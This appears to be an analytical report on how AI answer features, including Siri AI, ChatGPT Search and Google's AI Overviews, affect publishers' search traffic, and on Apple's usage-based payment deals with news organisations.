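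On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but never ChatGPT. The first group then used ChatGPT more, but the researchers detected no overall change in its use of ordinary search engines. The estimated change was almost exactly zero, with a margin of nearly four searches a week in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

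Households that had searched relatively little before February made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%. This is hard to take at face value, because they added only about one ChatGPT session every nine weeks, and each would have had to replace more than 30 searches to account for the fall. Some of their existing sessions may also have begun to replace searches, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole fall.

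The researchers also followed households that had just started using ChatGPT. These households' use of search engines rose for about four weeks, but after 20 weeks or more it was 39% below its earlier level. The households chose when to start, perhaps when a new job or project gave them more to look up, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change.

### A proposed study of Siri's release

Siri AI's uneven release would allow a similar comparison. No published study had used it by early December, so the design below is a new proposal, and its figures are invented.

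On 14 September, English-speaking iPhone users in the United Kingdom began to get Siri AI. Those in Ireland did not, because Ireland is in the EU. Many English-language sites have readers in both countries who look up similar things. A group of publishers could compare their iPhone visits from the two countries in the months before and after that date, using Android phones as a second comparison:

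| Change in weekly visits | United Kingdom | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| iPhones | −10% | −6% |
| Android phones | −3% | −2% |
| iPhones compared with Android phones | −7 points | −4 points |

UK iPhone visits fell by 10%, while UK Android visits fell by 3%, perhaps because Google changed its results. That is a gap of seven points. In Ireland, iPhone visits fell by four points more than Android visits, which Siri AI can't have caused because Irish iPhones don't have it. Subtracting the Irish gap from the UK gap gives an estimate that Siri AI reduced UK iPhone visits by three points.

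The publishers should count all visits, including direct ones. A count of Google visits alone would show the drop from searches that Siri replaced but leave out readers who tapped a link in Siri's answer and arrived without a referrer. The total would include both effects and would not change if the new version of Safari hid more referrers.

A second test could use the release of Siri AI in more languages, which AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) dates to 26 October. A Spanish-language recipe site could compare its iPhone readers in Mexico, who gained Siri AI in their own language that day, with those in Spain, who did not. A Portuguese-language site could do the same with Brazil and Portugal. Some Mexicans and Brazilians had probably used Siri AI in English since September, which would make the October change look smaller.

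*Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes a statement from Apple that Norwegian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Traditional Chinese will follow by the end of the year. Until then, sites in those languages could be compared with Japanese or Korean sites, and afterwards they could provide a third test.

Other comparisons are less promising. China has no Siri AI, but few people there use Google, so its search traffic is a poor guide to what would have happened elsewhere. France had no AI Overviews when *The Rise of AI Search* tested it in 2025. If that is still true, a change to Overviews could affect a French-language site's readers in Quebec but not those in France.

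Older iPhones, which can't run Siri AI, are hard to use as another comparison group because websites can't reliably identify them. Safari doesn't tell a website which model a visitor has, and screen size doesn't distinguish the standard iPhone 15 from the 15 Pro.

### Obstacles to the study

Few UK iPhone users got Siri AI on the first day. They needed a suitable phone running iOS 27, and many then had to join a waitlist, which slowed the release, according to Wankhede (2026) in *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?*. Any effect on traffic would therefore build up over weeks, and a sharp drop on 14 September would probably have another cause. Comparing August with November would make more sense than comparing the weeks on either side of the release.

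The effect may also be too small for one site to detect. If 30% of a site's UK iPhone visits came from people with Siri AI, and those people made 5% fewer visits, the total would fall by 1.5%. If a site had 1,000 iPhone visits a week from Ireland, that number would often change by 6% through chance alone. Dozens of publishers would have to combine several months of data, and they might be reluctant to show competitors their traffic.

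Publishers would have to use their own analytics or server logs, because estimates bought from an analytics company, though easier to get, are unsuitable. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, examined daily estimates from one such company, Similarweb, of visits from search engines to 7,791 large websites. Neither a worldwide Google disruption on 1 May 2024 nor a Bing outage of several hours later that month showed up clearly in the estimates. Companies like Similarweb fill gaps in their data with models, which can smooth away sudden changes or let a change in one source of traffic affect the estimate for another. Such estimates could easily miss a change caused by Siri too.

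Google was changing its search results during the same months, and it doesn't announce every change to how often Overviews appear. The Android comparison controls for changes that affect all phones in a country, but not for changes that affect iPhones differently. Google made its opt-out from AI answers available worldwide two weeks before Siri AI came out, so researchers should exclude any site that used it in September.

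Apple also releases new iPhones every September, and they may attract different numbers of Android owners in each country. Publishers could check for this by running the same comparison on September 2025, when Apple released new phones and iOS 26 but no Siri AI. If UK iPhone visits also fell by three points relative to Ireland that year, the 2026 result would not be evidence that Siri AI reduced traffic.

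## Traffic counts from publishers and analytics companies

Analytics companies already track thousands of sites, so publishers who want to combine their traffic data don't have to start from nothing. But as of 5 December, no figures from Chartbeat, Similarweb, Cloudflare or any publisher had surfaced that isolate visits from Siri, or from Apple's services generally, since the release on 14 September. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) gives the nearest available figure, 2.5 billion Siri requests a day. That presumably includes timers, phone calls and text messages, so it gives little idea of how many questions Siri answers from the web.

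The existing counts can still show how much search traffic publishers had left when Siri AI launched and how many visits other AI assistants send them.

### Chartbeat's counts of search visits

Chartbeat sells software that shows publishers which articles people are reading and how readers reach them. It counts visits on its clients' own pages rather than estimating them from a panel. But most of its clients are news and media companies, so they aren't a random sample of the web. Chartbeat also has an interest in persuading them that they can adapt with the right analytics.

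Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) draws on more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries, according to Chartbeat's download page, and breaks down the fall in search traffic by size of site:

| Average daily pageviews | Change in traffic from search |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 (small) | −60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 (medium) | −47% |
| More than 100,000 (large) | −22% |

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*, which reported Chartbeat's figures as an exclusive, says small sites lost 60% of their search traffic over the past two years. Chartbeat's own chart labels the figures "YoY" (year over year), although the text around it discusses two years. If the label is right, the 60% loss happened in one year.

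Chartbeat also doesn't say when it measured each site's size. If it used recent pageviews, a site that had dropped from 12,000 a day to 8,000 would count as small, and its loss would be included in the small sites' total. This would exaggerate the difference between small and large sites, though probably not create it.

Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's fall, according to Chartbeat figures in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Together, the two declines imply a loss of about half. In a survey described in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, 280 media leaders had expected search traffic to fall 43% over three years.

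All of that happened before Siri AI came out. Chartbeat's figures for July to September 2026 include the assistant's first two and a half weeks, when few people had it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* that search supplied 12% of North American pageviews in that quarter, down from 21% a year earlier. The share fell in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks and rose only in Africa. But the North American share had already fallen to 13% by the start of 2026, so there is no sign of a drop that Siri might have caused.

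Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower search share doesn't by itself mean fewer visits from search, because other traffic may have grown. But Chartbeat says total traffic across its network has held steady. If that is also true of North America, a fall from 21% to 12% means 43% fewer pageviews from search, close to the 40% in the July figures.

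### Why total pageviews held up

Weekly pageviews at Chartbeat's clients fell only 6%, from an average of 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. The fall was small partly because internal traffic, in which a reader moves from one page of a site to another, grew from about 38% to 41% of pageviews at news and media sites. A site can lose readers without losing pageviews if those who remain open more pages. For example, 100 visitors who open 1.6 pages each produce 160 pageviews, and so do 80 visitors who open two each.

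Visits that Chartbeat calls "dark social" also grew, from 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. These visits, such as those from emails and messaging apps, arrive without a referrer, but Chartbeat doesn't class them as direct. It sees the growth as a sign of "genuine reader enthusiasm". Some of the growth could equally come from people tapping links in AI apps, or from ordinary visits that have lost their referrer.

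Search traffic can look steady when it includes Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google picks for people who haven't searched for anything. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn't traditional Search* reports Chartbeat data showing that 565 American and British news publishers got 19% of their traffic from search, including Discover, in July 2025, about the same as in early 2019. PPC Land puts Discover at about two-thirds of Google's traffic to news organisations. Siri's answers compete more directly with the remaining third than with Discover.

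### SparkToro's estimate of zero-click searches

SparkToro, which sells audience-research software, published the most widely quoted estimate of the share of searches that end without a click. *Less than One third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) puts it at 68.01% of US Google searches for January to April 2026, up from 60.45% in 2024. Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's chief executive, based the estimate on browsing records from Similarweb. He has also co-written a forthcoming book, *Zero Click Marketing*, so a high number helps him sell both the software and the book.

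The method isn't precise enough to justify the two decimal places. Fishkin assumed that two-thirds of searches happen on phones and that a phone search is over after ten seconds of inactivity. Someone who reads an AI Overview for 15 seconds and then taps a link might therefore count as not having clicked. He also had no data from Google's own search app, where he thinks people click even less.

SparkToro counts a visit to YouTube or Google Maps as a click, so more than 68% of searches send nobody to an outside website. Search Engine Roundtable cites a chart from the same study that shows 276 clicks to the open web per 1,000 searches, which means at least 72% of searches produced no such clicks.

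The rise since 2024 is less certain than the current level, because the 2024 figure came from a different panel, run by Datos. Fishkin considers the rise "almost certainly driven" by AI Overviews, which he says now appear on more than 20% of searches. In the randomised experiment, an Overview raised the chance that a search led to no outside click by 18 percentage points. At that rate, Overviews on 20% of searches would account for 3.6 points, or about half of the increase.

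Much of the rest could come from people searching again. The share of searches followed by another search rose by 7.2 points, almost as much as the zero-click share did. If someone needs two searches instead of one to find and open a page, the zero-click rate rises from zero to 50%, but the publisher still gets the visit.

Datos' own recent figures are very different. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, zero-click searches fell from 24.5% of US desktop searches in December 2025 to 22.4% in March 2026. Ordinary clicks made up 44.9%, which leaves about a third of searches with some other outcome. Datos probably puts repeat searches in that third, whereas SparkToro counts them as zero-click, so the two zero-click percentages measure different things.

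### How many visits AI assistants send

In every large count, AI assistants supply about 1% or less of visits. Chartbeat found that they supplied less than 1% of pageviews, although referrals from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year. The marketing company Conductor found an average of 1% across ten industries, with ChatGPT supplying 87.4% of those visits, according to Digiday's *The state of AI referral traffic in 2025* (2025). Using Similarweb estimates for September 2026, locaihost_data (2026) found in *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits* that chatbots sent those sites 0.52% of their visits and search engines sent 28 times as many.

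These shares understate traffic from AI assistants, because many taps in AI phone apps arrive without a referrer. But search's share of North American pageviews fell by nine points in a year. Even if AI assistants supplied 1% of pageviews and all of it was new, they would have replaced only a ninth of that loss.

Jarboe (2026), in *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*, reports from Similarweb data that 95% of ChatGPT's outbound clicks go to a handful of sites. According to Salience, a marketing agency, the share of AI referrals landing on homepages rose from about 25% to nearly 60% within three weeks of a ChatGPT update on 7 May 2026. Apple could change where Siri sends people just as abruptly, and a publisher might then mistakenly attribute the change in traffic to its own pages.

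Cloudflare publishes another measure, the number of pages a company's crawler requests for each visitor the company sends back. Digiday reports that this ratio peaked in 2025 at 500,000 to one for Anthropic and 3,700 to one for OpenAI, but gives no figure for Apple. Cloudflare could easily count Applebot's requests, but if visits from Siri carry no referrer, the ratio would look very high however many visitors Siri sent.

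### Google's reply

Google denies that its AI features have caused a general collapse in traffic. In August 2025, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, argued in a blog post that total clicks to websites were roughly stable from year to year and that the average click had become more valuable. In her view, individual sites gain and lose visitors for many reasons, including changes in what people want to read or watch. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* quotes her as writing that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic". Google has since told Digiday that people search more when they have AI Overviews, and that it sends "billions of clicks to websites every day".

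Reid's claim about the total and Chartbeat's counts can both be true, because Google counts clicks to all websites, while Chartbeat counts only those to its clients' sites. If Google sent websites 1,000 clicks in each of two years, but the number going to news sites fell from 300 to 200, news sites would lose a third of their visits from Google even though the total stayed the same.

Google's total clicks also depend on how often people search, while SparkToro measures what happens after each search. In SparkToro's figures, the share of searches with any click fell from about 41.5% to 32% in two years. Total clicks would have stayed level only if searches had grown by about 30%. Searches could have grown that much, but Reid gave no totals that outsiders could check. Her post also predates the steepest part of Chartbeat's decline. The more recent statement about billions of clicks doesn't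 show whether clicks have fallen since then, because Google could lose half its clicks and still send billions.

Overviews could be reducing clicks even if the total is stable, because clicks might otherwise have grown. The randomised experiment is better evidence of their effect than any traffic count.

Publishers' trade bodies have responded to Google with their own figures. Digital Content Next, whose members include The New York Times and Condé Nast, surveyed 19 members about their Google referrals over eight weeks in May and June 2025. The median decline from a year earlier was 10% overall, 7% for news brands and 14% for the rest. The 25% in Digiday's headline is the largest loss in the range that most members reported, so it overstates the typical loss.

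The Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, gave the CMA a more striking example. The click-through rate of a lifestyle publisher's page on getting rid of a certain insect fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year. The page remained on Google's first page of results, and its impressions stayed fairly steady, so people were still searching for the topic. However, it could have slipped from first place to eighth, which would also reduce clicks, and the association presumably chose an example that helped its case.

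Google's claim that traffic changes vary between sites is better supported. In the third quarter of 2025, the magazine publisher People Inc. reported search losses that hurt its advertising revenue, while USA Today Co. and Ziff Davis reported small increases in traffic, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*.

### Whether fewer visits can be worth more

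Companies that sell AI products often argue that assistants send fewer visitors but better ones. Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, from a company that sells software for tracking brands in AI answers, claims that AI "takes clicks in one place and hands back visits in another". The most useful numbers come from Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels*, which covers a month of visits to 1,277 domains:

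| Where visitors came from | Sign-ups | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 1.66% | 1.34% |
| Search | 0.15% | 0.55% |
| Direct | 0.13% | 0.41% |
| Social media | 0.46% | 0.37% |

Copilot, which Microsoft also makes, had the highest subscription rate, at 15 times the rate for search. Clarity doesn't report how many visitors that comparison covers. It detects these events automatically and labels the rates "CTR", or click-through rate, so it may have counted clicks on a subscribe button rather than completed payments. Nearly half of the domains recorded no sign-ups or subscriptions from AI visitors during the month.

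Even if the rates are accurate, they only partly make up for the lost visits. Suppose a newspaper loses 900 visits from search and gains 100 from AI assistants, which is roughly the best ratio that Chartbeat's figures allow. It loses about five subscriptions and gains one or two. Newsletter sign-ups rise very slightly, with 1.4 lost and 1.7 gained. Advertising income falls because the newspaper has 800 fewer visits overall.

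The subscription rate may also rise without the publisher gaining any more subscribers. If 100 people visit from a search engine and two subscribe, the rate is 2%. If an assistant then answers 80 of the others, so that only 20 people visit and the same two subscribe, the rate rises to 10%, and each visitor looks five times as valuable.

Chartbeat is less enthusiastic about AI visitors to news sites, writing in *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* that they "get their answer and leave". Its evidence is that AI platforms bring news sites only 4.8 pageviews per article, compared with 10.6 for home and garden sites. But pageviews per article don't measure how long visitors stay, and news sites publish many articles that an assistant will never link to, which could lower their average. The higher figure is more encouraging for gardening sites, whose pages stay useful for years.

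### Other causes of the decline

Chartbeat recorded fewer visitors from Google but can't determine why. Google regularly changes how it ranks pages, and a site that drops from second place to ninth will lose visits whether or not an AI Overview appears. The site's owner can check for a drop in ranking in Search Console, but the published totals combine sites that fell in the rankings with sites that didn't.

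News cycles also affect the comparison. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that visits to top American news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The first month included a presidential election, and the last was in the middle of summer.

Chartbeat's figures have a similar problem. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports a 33% fall in Google search referrals in the year to November 2025, but only a 21% fall since May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, referrals must have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, so part of the 33% fall was a return from an unusually busy period.

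Some of the losses also began before AI answers were common. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a 55% fall in Business Insider's search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. Google launched AI Overviews only in the last year of that period. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) describes another SparkToro study, which found that visits to the million largest websites peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, and had fallen 12.2% by the third quarter of 2026. Similarweb's estimates for that study leave out apps, where people now spend time they might once have spent on websites.

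Social platforms can reduce search traffic indirectly. If Facebook shows people fewer of a newspaper's stories, fewer of them may later search for the newspaper by name. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that these searches and direct visits had been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. By contrast, Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports that direct traffic grew in Chartbeat's latest annual data.

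Part of that disagreement might come from Safari, which began hiding many more referrers with iOS 26 in September 2025. If half of a site's visitors from Google use iPhones, that change alone could cut its recorded Google visits by about a quarter, and direct traffic would appear to grow. Chartbeat may identify visits differently, and its search figures were already falling before iOS 26. But their largest quarterly drop in North America, from 21% to 16% of pageviews, came in the last three months of 2025, as people were installing iOS 26.

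## Apple's payments to news publishers

On 30 November 2026, Apple announced agreements with news publishers to use their reporting in Siri AI's answers. Apple reportedly pays them according to how much of their work it uses, whether or not anyone taps a link, so a missing referrer matters less to these publishers.

### From talks to partnerships

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 12 August that Apple had spent months approaching publishers about multiyear agreements, citing people familiar with the talks. Mendes, in *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, quotes the Journal as saying that Apple had proposed to pay publishers when it used their content, and had "discussed a possible nine-figure budget for the payments". Apple declined to comment.

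Katz (2026) describes the nine-figure sum (at least $100 million) as a budget for the payments overall, though the headline of that follow-up article, *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content*, could suggest that each publisher would get that much. It is unclear whether Apple meant the budget to last one year or several.

In its November statement, Apple named 21 participating organisations:

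- **United States:** Associated Press, The Atlantic, Axios, CNN, Condé Nast, Hearst, Los Angeles Times, Newsmax, People Inc., Sports Illustrated, The Washington Post and USA Today Co.
- **United Kingdom:** BBC, The Guardian and The Telegraph
- **Canada:** The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and Toronto Star
- **Elsewhere:** Australian Broadcasting Corporation, RNZ (New Zealand) and The Chosun Daily (South Korea)

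The New York Times, Reuters and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, are not on the list. They may still have agreements, because the list ends with "and many more". Apple says more publishers will join as Siri AI reaches more countries.

None of the 21 is based in the EU. The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year* pointed out in August that European publishers could sign, but would earn less from payment by use while iPhones in the EU lacked Siri AI. A French newspaper would earn its share mainly from questions asked on Macs or outside the EU.

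### What Apple gets

Apple says it will use "past and real-time reporting" from its partners in world-knowledge answers. But Applebot already collects news pages, and Siri can answer from them unless the publisher opts out, so it isn't obvious what Apple needed to buy.

Apple may be paying for articles that Siri couldn't otherwise use. Under Apple's rules, Siri doesn't answer from pages marked as paywalled, and some of the partners depend on subscriptions. An agreement could also give Apple new stories faster than a crawler would find them. It also gives Apple permission to use the articles, which is worth more now that publishers are suing AI companies over the use of their work, as Reuters noted in reporting the deals.

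Apple has bought rights from publishers before. The Next Web cites a New York Times report from December 2023 that Apple had discussed deals worth at least $50 million to train its models on the archives of Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC, which then owned the business now called People Inc. The November statement is about answers and doesn't mention training.

### What is known about the money

Apple calls the agreements "commercial partnerships," and Telecompaper's *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses* reports that the companies disclosed no financial details. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* cites two people familiar with the deals, who said Apple has set aside a pool of money and will pay publishers from it based on how much Apple uses their content.

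This fits the Journal's August report but doesn't confirm the nine-figure budget, which was only a possibility under discussion. It also doesn't show whether the pool is fixed. Apple could divide the same amount every month, add money as Siri becomes more popular, or pay a set price for each use until the money runs out. A publisher's income could be very different under each arrangement.

### How a fixed pool would work

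Suppose Apple sets aside $10 million a month and divides all of it among its partners. Each publisher's payment is then:

Payment = $10 million × (the publisher's uses ÷ all partners' uses)

In the first month, Siri uses partners' articles 100 million times. One newspaper's articles account for a million of those uses, or 1%, and the newspaper gets $100,000, or ten cents a use. The table shows what it would earn in other months, and what it would earn if Apple paid ten cents a use with no limit. All the figures are invented.

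| What happens | All partners' uses | The newspaper's uses | Share of a fixed pool | At ten cents a use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 million | 1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Siri uses every partner twice as much | 200 million | 2 million | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Total use doubles, but the newspaper's rises by half | 200 million | 1.5 million | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| New partners join and add 25 million uses | 125 million | 1 million | $80,000 | $100,000 |
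| Siri uses every partner half as much | 50 million | 500,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The second row should worry publishers most. If people ask Siri twice as many questions, and some of those questions replace searches, the newspaper loses more visits from search engines without getting any more money from Apple. In the third row, Siri uses 50% more of the newspaper's articles, but the newspaper's income from Apple falls by a quarter. The fourth row matters because Apple has promised to add partners. Apple would need to enlarge the pool to keep existing partners from losing money. Existing partners would also lose out if Siri mostly used the new partners' articles in place of theirs.

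A fixed pool does protect publishers if people use Siri less, as the last row shows. Payment per use with a monthly limit of $10 million would be worse for them than either arrangement in the table, because their income would fall when use fell but could not rise above the limit.

### Whether the payments could replace lost clicks

The payment per use depends heavily on the missing numbers, so any estimate is very rough. Siri reportedly handles 2.5 billion requests a day. If it used one partner article to answer 1% of them, that would be about nine billion uses a year, and a pool of $100 million a year would pay about 1.1 cents per use.

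In an earlier example, websites lost ten visits for every 100 answers from Siri. At three cents of advertising income per visit, the amount the small site in the first section earned, those visits were worth 30 cents. The partners would receive more from Apple than they lost in advertising. But if 10% of requests used a partner's article, the same pool would pay only 11 cents per hundred answers, and the partners would lose money. They might also lose subscribers, which the calculation leaves out. Only the number of requests comes from a published report, so the calculation doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

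### Payment by use or a guaranteed fee

Most large AI companies that pay news publishers have agreed to guaranteed fees in return for broad access. The Next Web cites OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, potentially worth more than $250 million over five years (about $50 million a year), and Amazon's agreement to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

The Next Web describes both sums as guaranteed minimums, which the publisher receives whether or not anyone reads its work. That is doubtful for News Corp, because the word "potentially" suggests that some of the $250 million may depend on conditions. But the contrast with Apple's usage-based payments is fair. If Apple's pool were $100 million a year, a publisher would need to account for 20% to 25% of all use to earn what The New York Times gets from Amazon. An equal split among the 21 named organisations would give each about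 $4.8 million a year.

With a guaranteed fee, the AI company risks paying for articles that nobody asks about, while payment by use shifts that risk to the publisher. The publisher then earns more when it breaks a big story and less when Siri's users ask mostly about subjects it doesn't cover. A large newspaper that can negotiate a good fee should probably prefer the fee. Payment by use could suit smaller publishers better, since Apple can sign them without first guessing what they are worth.

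### Who counts the uses

If Apple pays by use, it has to count or at least estimate how often Siri uses each partner's work, so it probably has some of the figures that Rijo complained publishers don't get. Apple still doesn't report them publicly, and it is unclear from the available accounts of the deals whether partners can see their own counts. The Next Web warned in August that publishers can't audit payment by use unless they can see the count.

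Apple also hasn't explained what it counts as a use. Suppose Siri retrieves eight articles for an answer, takes facts from three and links to one. Apple could reasonably pay all eight publishers, the three whose facts it used, or only the one it linked to. If it paid only for links, it would owe nothing for the three top weekend stories that Siri gave Scire without links, even if all three came from partners.

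Republished articles make this harder. Many newspapers publish Associated Press stories, so when Siri takes one from a newspaper's website, Apple has to decide whether to credit the Associated Press, the newspaper or both. USA Today Co. has a similar problem with the article Siri cited from Yahoo News.

A publisher paid from a fixed pool can't check its payment from its own count alone, because it also needs the total for all partners. Apple could let an independent auditor check the total without showing publishers each other's figures.

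### Paid and unpaid sources

In September, Rijo described a one-sided exchange for all publishers. Apple has since made some of them eligible for payment. The Washington Post can now earn money from a Siri answer even if nobody taps it. The Boston Globe, which is not on Apple's list, may get only occasional visits, though Siri linked to its homepage on the day of the announcement.

The gardening site is in the same position as the Globe, but with less chance of an offer. Apple describes the programme as being for news content and has given no sign that it will pay specialist sites. People Inc., however, publishes gardening advice in titles such as Better Homes & Gardens. If its agreement covers those pages, Siri could use either publisher's site to answer the question about yellow peace lily leaves, but Apple might pay only People Inc.

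The form of payment could also affect which pages Siri uses. If Apple pays for each use, it can save money by answering from an unpaid page. With a fixed pool, a partner's article costs Apple nothing extra, so Apple may use partners' articles more to get the most from money it has already committed. There is no evidence that Apple favours either paid or unpaid pages. Only one of the seven links Scire got led to a partner's article, the copy on Yahoo, but she ran her test on the day Apple announced the deals.

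### Apple, its partners and everyone else

Apple says the deals make Siri's answers more timely and accurate, support journalism, and let users tap through to read more. Better access to articles could well improve accuracy, because a model can answer questions about recent events more reliably if it has the news reports about them.

Siri can still misreport an article. In late 2024, an Apple feature that summarised news notifications wrongly told users that the BBC had reported the suicide of a murder suspect. Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025 and brought it back that July with a warning. The BBC is now one of Apple's partners, so it has more to gain from Siri's use of its journalism, but a false answer that cites the BBC could damage its reputation.

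In the Associated Press's *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, chief revenue officer Kristin Heitmann says technology companies must work with the news industry on commercial models that "both protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation". Her support is unsurprising because the Associated Press earns much of its money by selling its reporting to other organisations, and Apple is one more customer. A newspaper that depends on visits to its own site has more to lose if Siri answers its readers' questions.

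Trade bodies' response has been muted so far. The headline of the News/Media Alliance's *Apple Announces Partnership with News Organizations to Expand access to News Content* (2026) is almost identical to Apple's own. The Alliance, which represents American publishers, was warmer about an earlier agreement between OpenAI and the German publisher Axel Springer. Its president, Danielle Coffey, called such arrangements "a good start in setting benchmarks for payment", but also said the Alliance was working on an option for all publishers. Apple's programme falls short of that standard, since the company's statement gives no criteria for joining and no way to apply.

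By 5 December, no public objection to the Apple deals had surfaced from a publisher outside the programme. The nearest was a more general complaint from ten days before the announcement. In *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, Nakashima (2026), writing for a small news organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, says that AI bots take journalism from all over the internet and reuse it without credit, but he doesn't accuse Apple.

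Independent local publishers would have good reason to object. Chartbeat found that small sites have lost a larger share of their search traffic than large ones, and small sites also have less bargaining power. The Tennessean and The Arizona Republic are in Apple's programme because USA Today Co. owns them. An independent newspaper of the same size, with equally useful reporting, would have to wait for Apple to approach it or persuade Apple to make a deal.

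### Blocking bots to get a deal

Some publishers try to create that pressure by disallowing every bot they haven't approved. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Dow Jones, the News Corp company that publishes the Journal, adopted this policy in May. It now allows more than 60 named bots, including three from OpenAI, which pays News Corp. Nolly Evans, Dow Jones' chief development officer, says the policy is a message to other companies that "they must negotiate and partner directly with us".

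Southern (2026) reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time had also switched to lists of approved crawlers by June. The practice is still rare. Deck cites an analysis by Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, which found that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallowed all bots by default.

Two of Apple's partners were restricting bots before they signed. The Atlantic said late last year that it allowed only bots that were covered by its licensing deals or brought it significant traffic. People Inc. began blocking bots by default early in 2026, which raised the number it blocked from 2,000 to more than 30,000. It uses technical barriers as well as robots.txt, which a bot can ignore.

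The two companies' deals are weak evidence that blocking works, though it may have helped them. Apple wanted well-known news sources and might have approached both companies anyway. Reuters and Dow Jones also restrict bots, but neither is on Apple's list. Publishers have other reasons to block bots, which cost money to serve and don't buy subscriptions. Known Agents found that bots made about 34% of page views across more than 5,000 randomly selected websites, and that 29% of those bots were related to AI.

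A publisher that wants to pressure Apple also has to name Applebot in its robots.txt file, because Applebot may otherwise follow a rule that lets Googlebot in. The publisher gives up less if it uses the nosnippet tag to withhold answers during negotiations, since the tag doesn't remove it from Apple's search results.

Either way, the threat works only if Apple can't easily get the same information elsewhere, so a newspaper with exclusive stories has a better chance of a deal than the gardening site.
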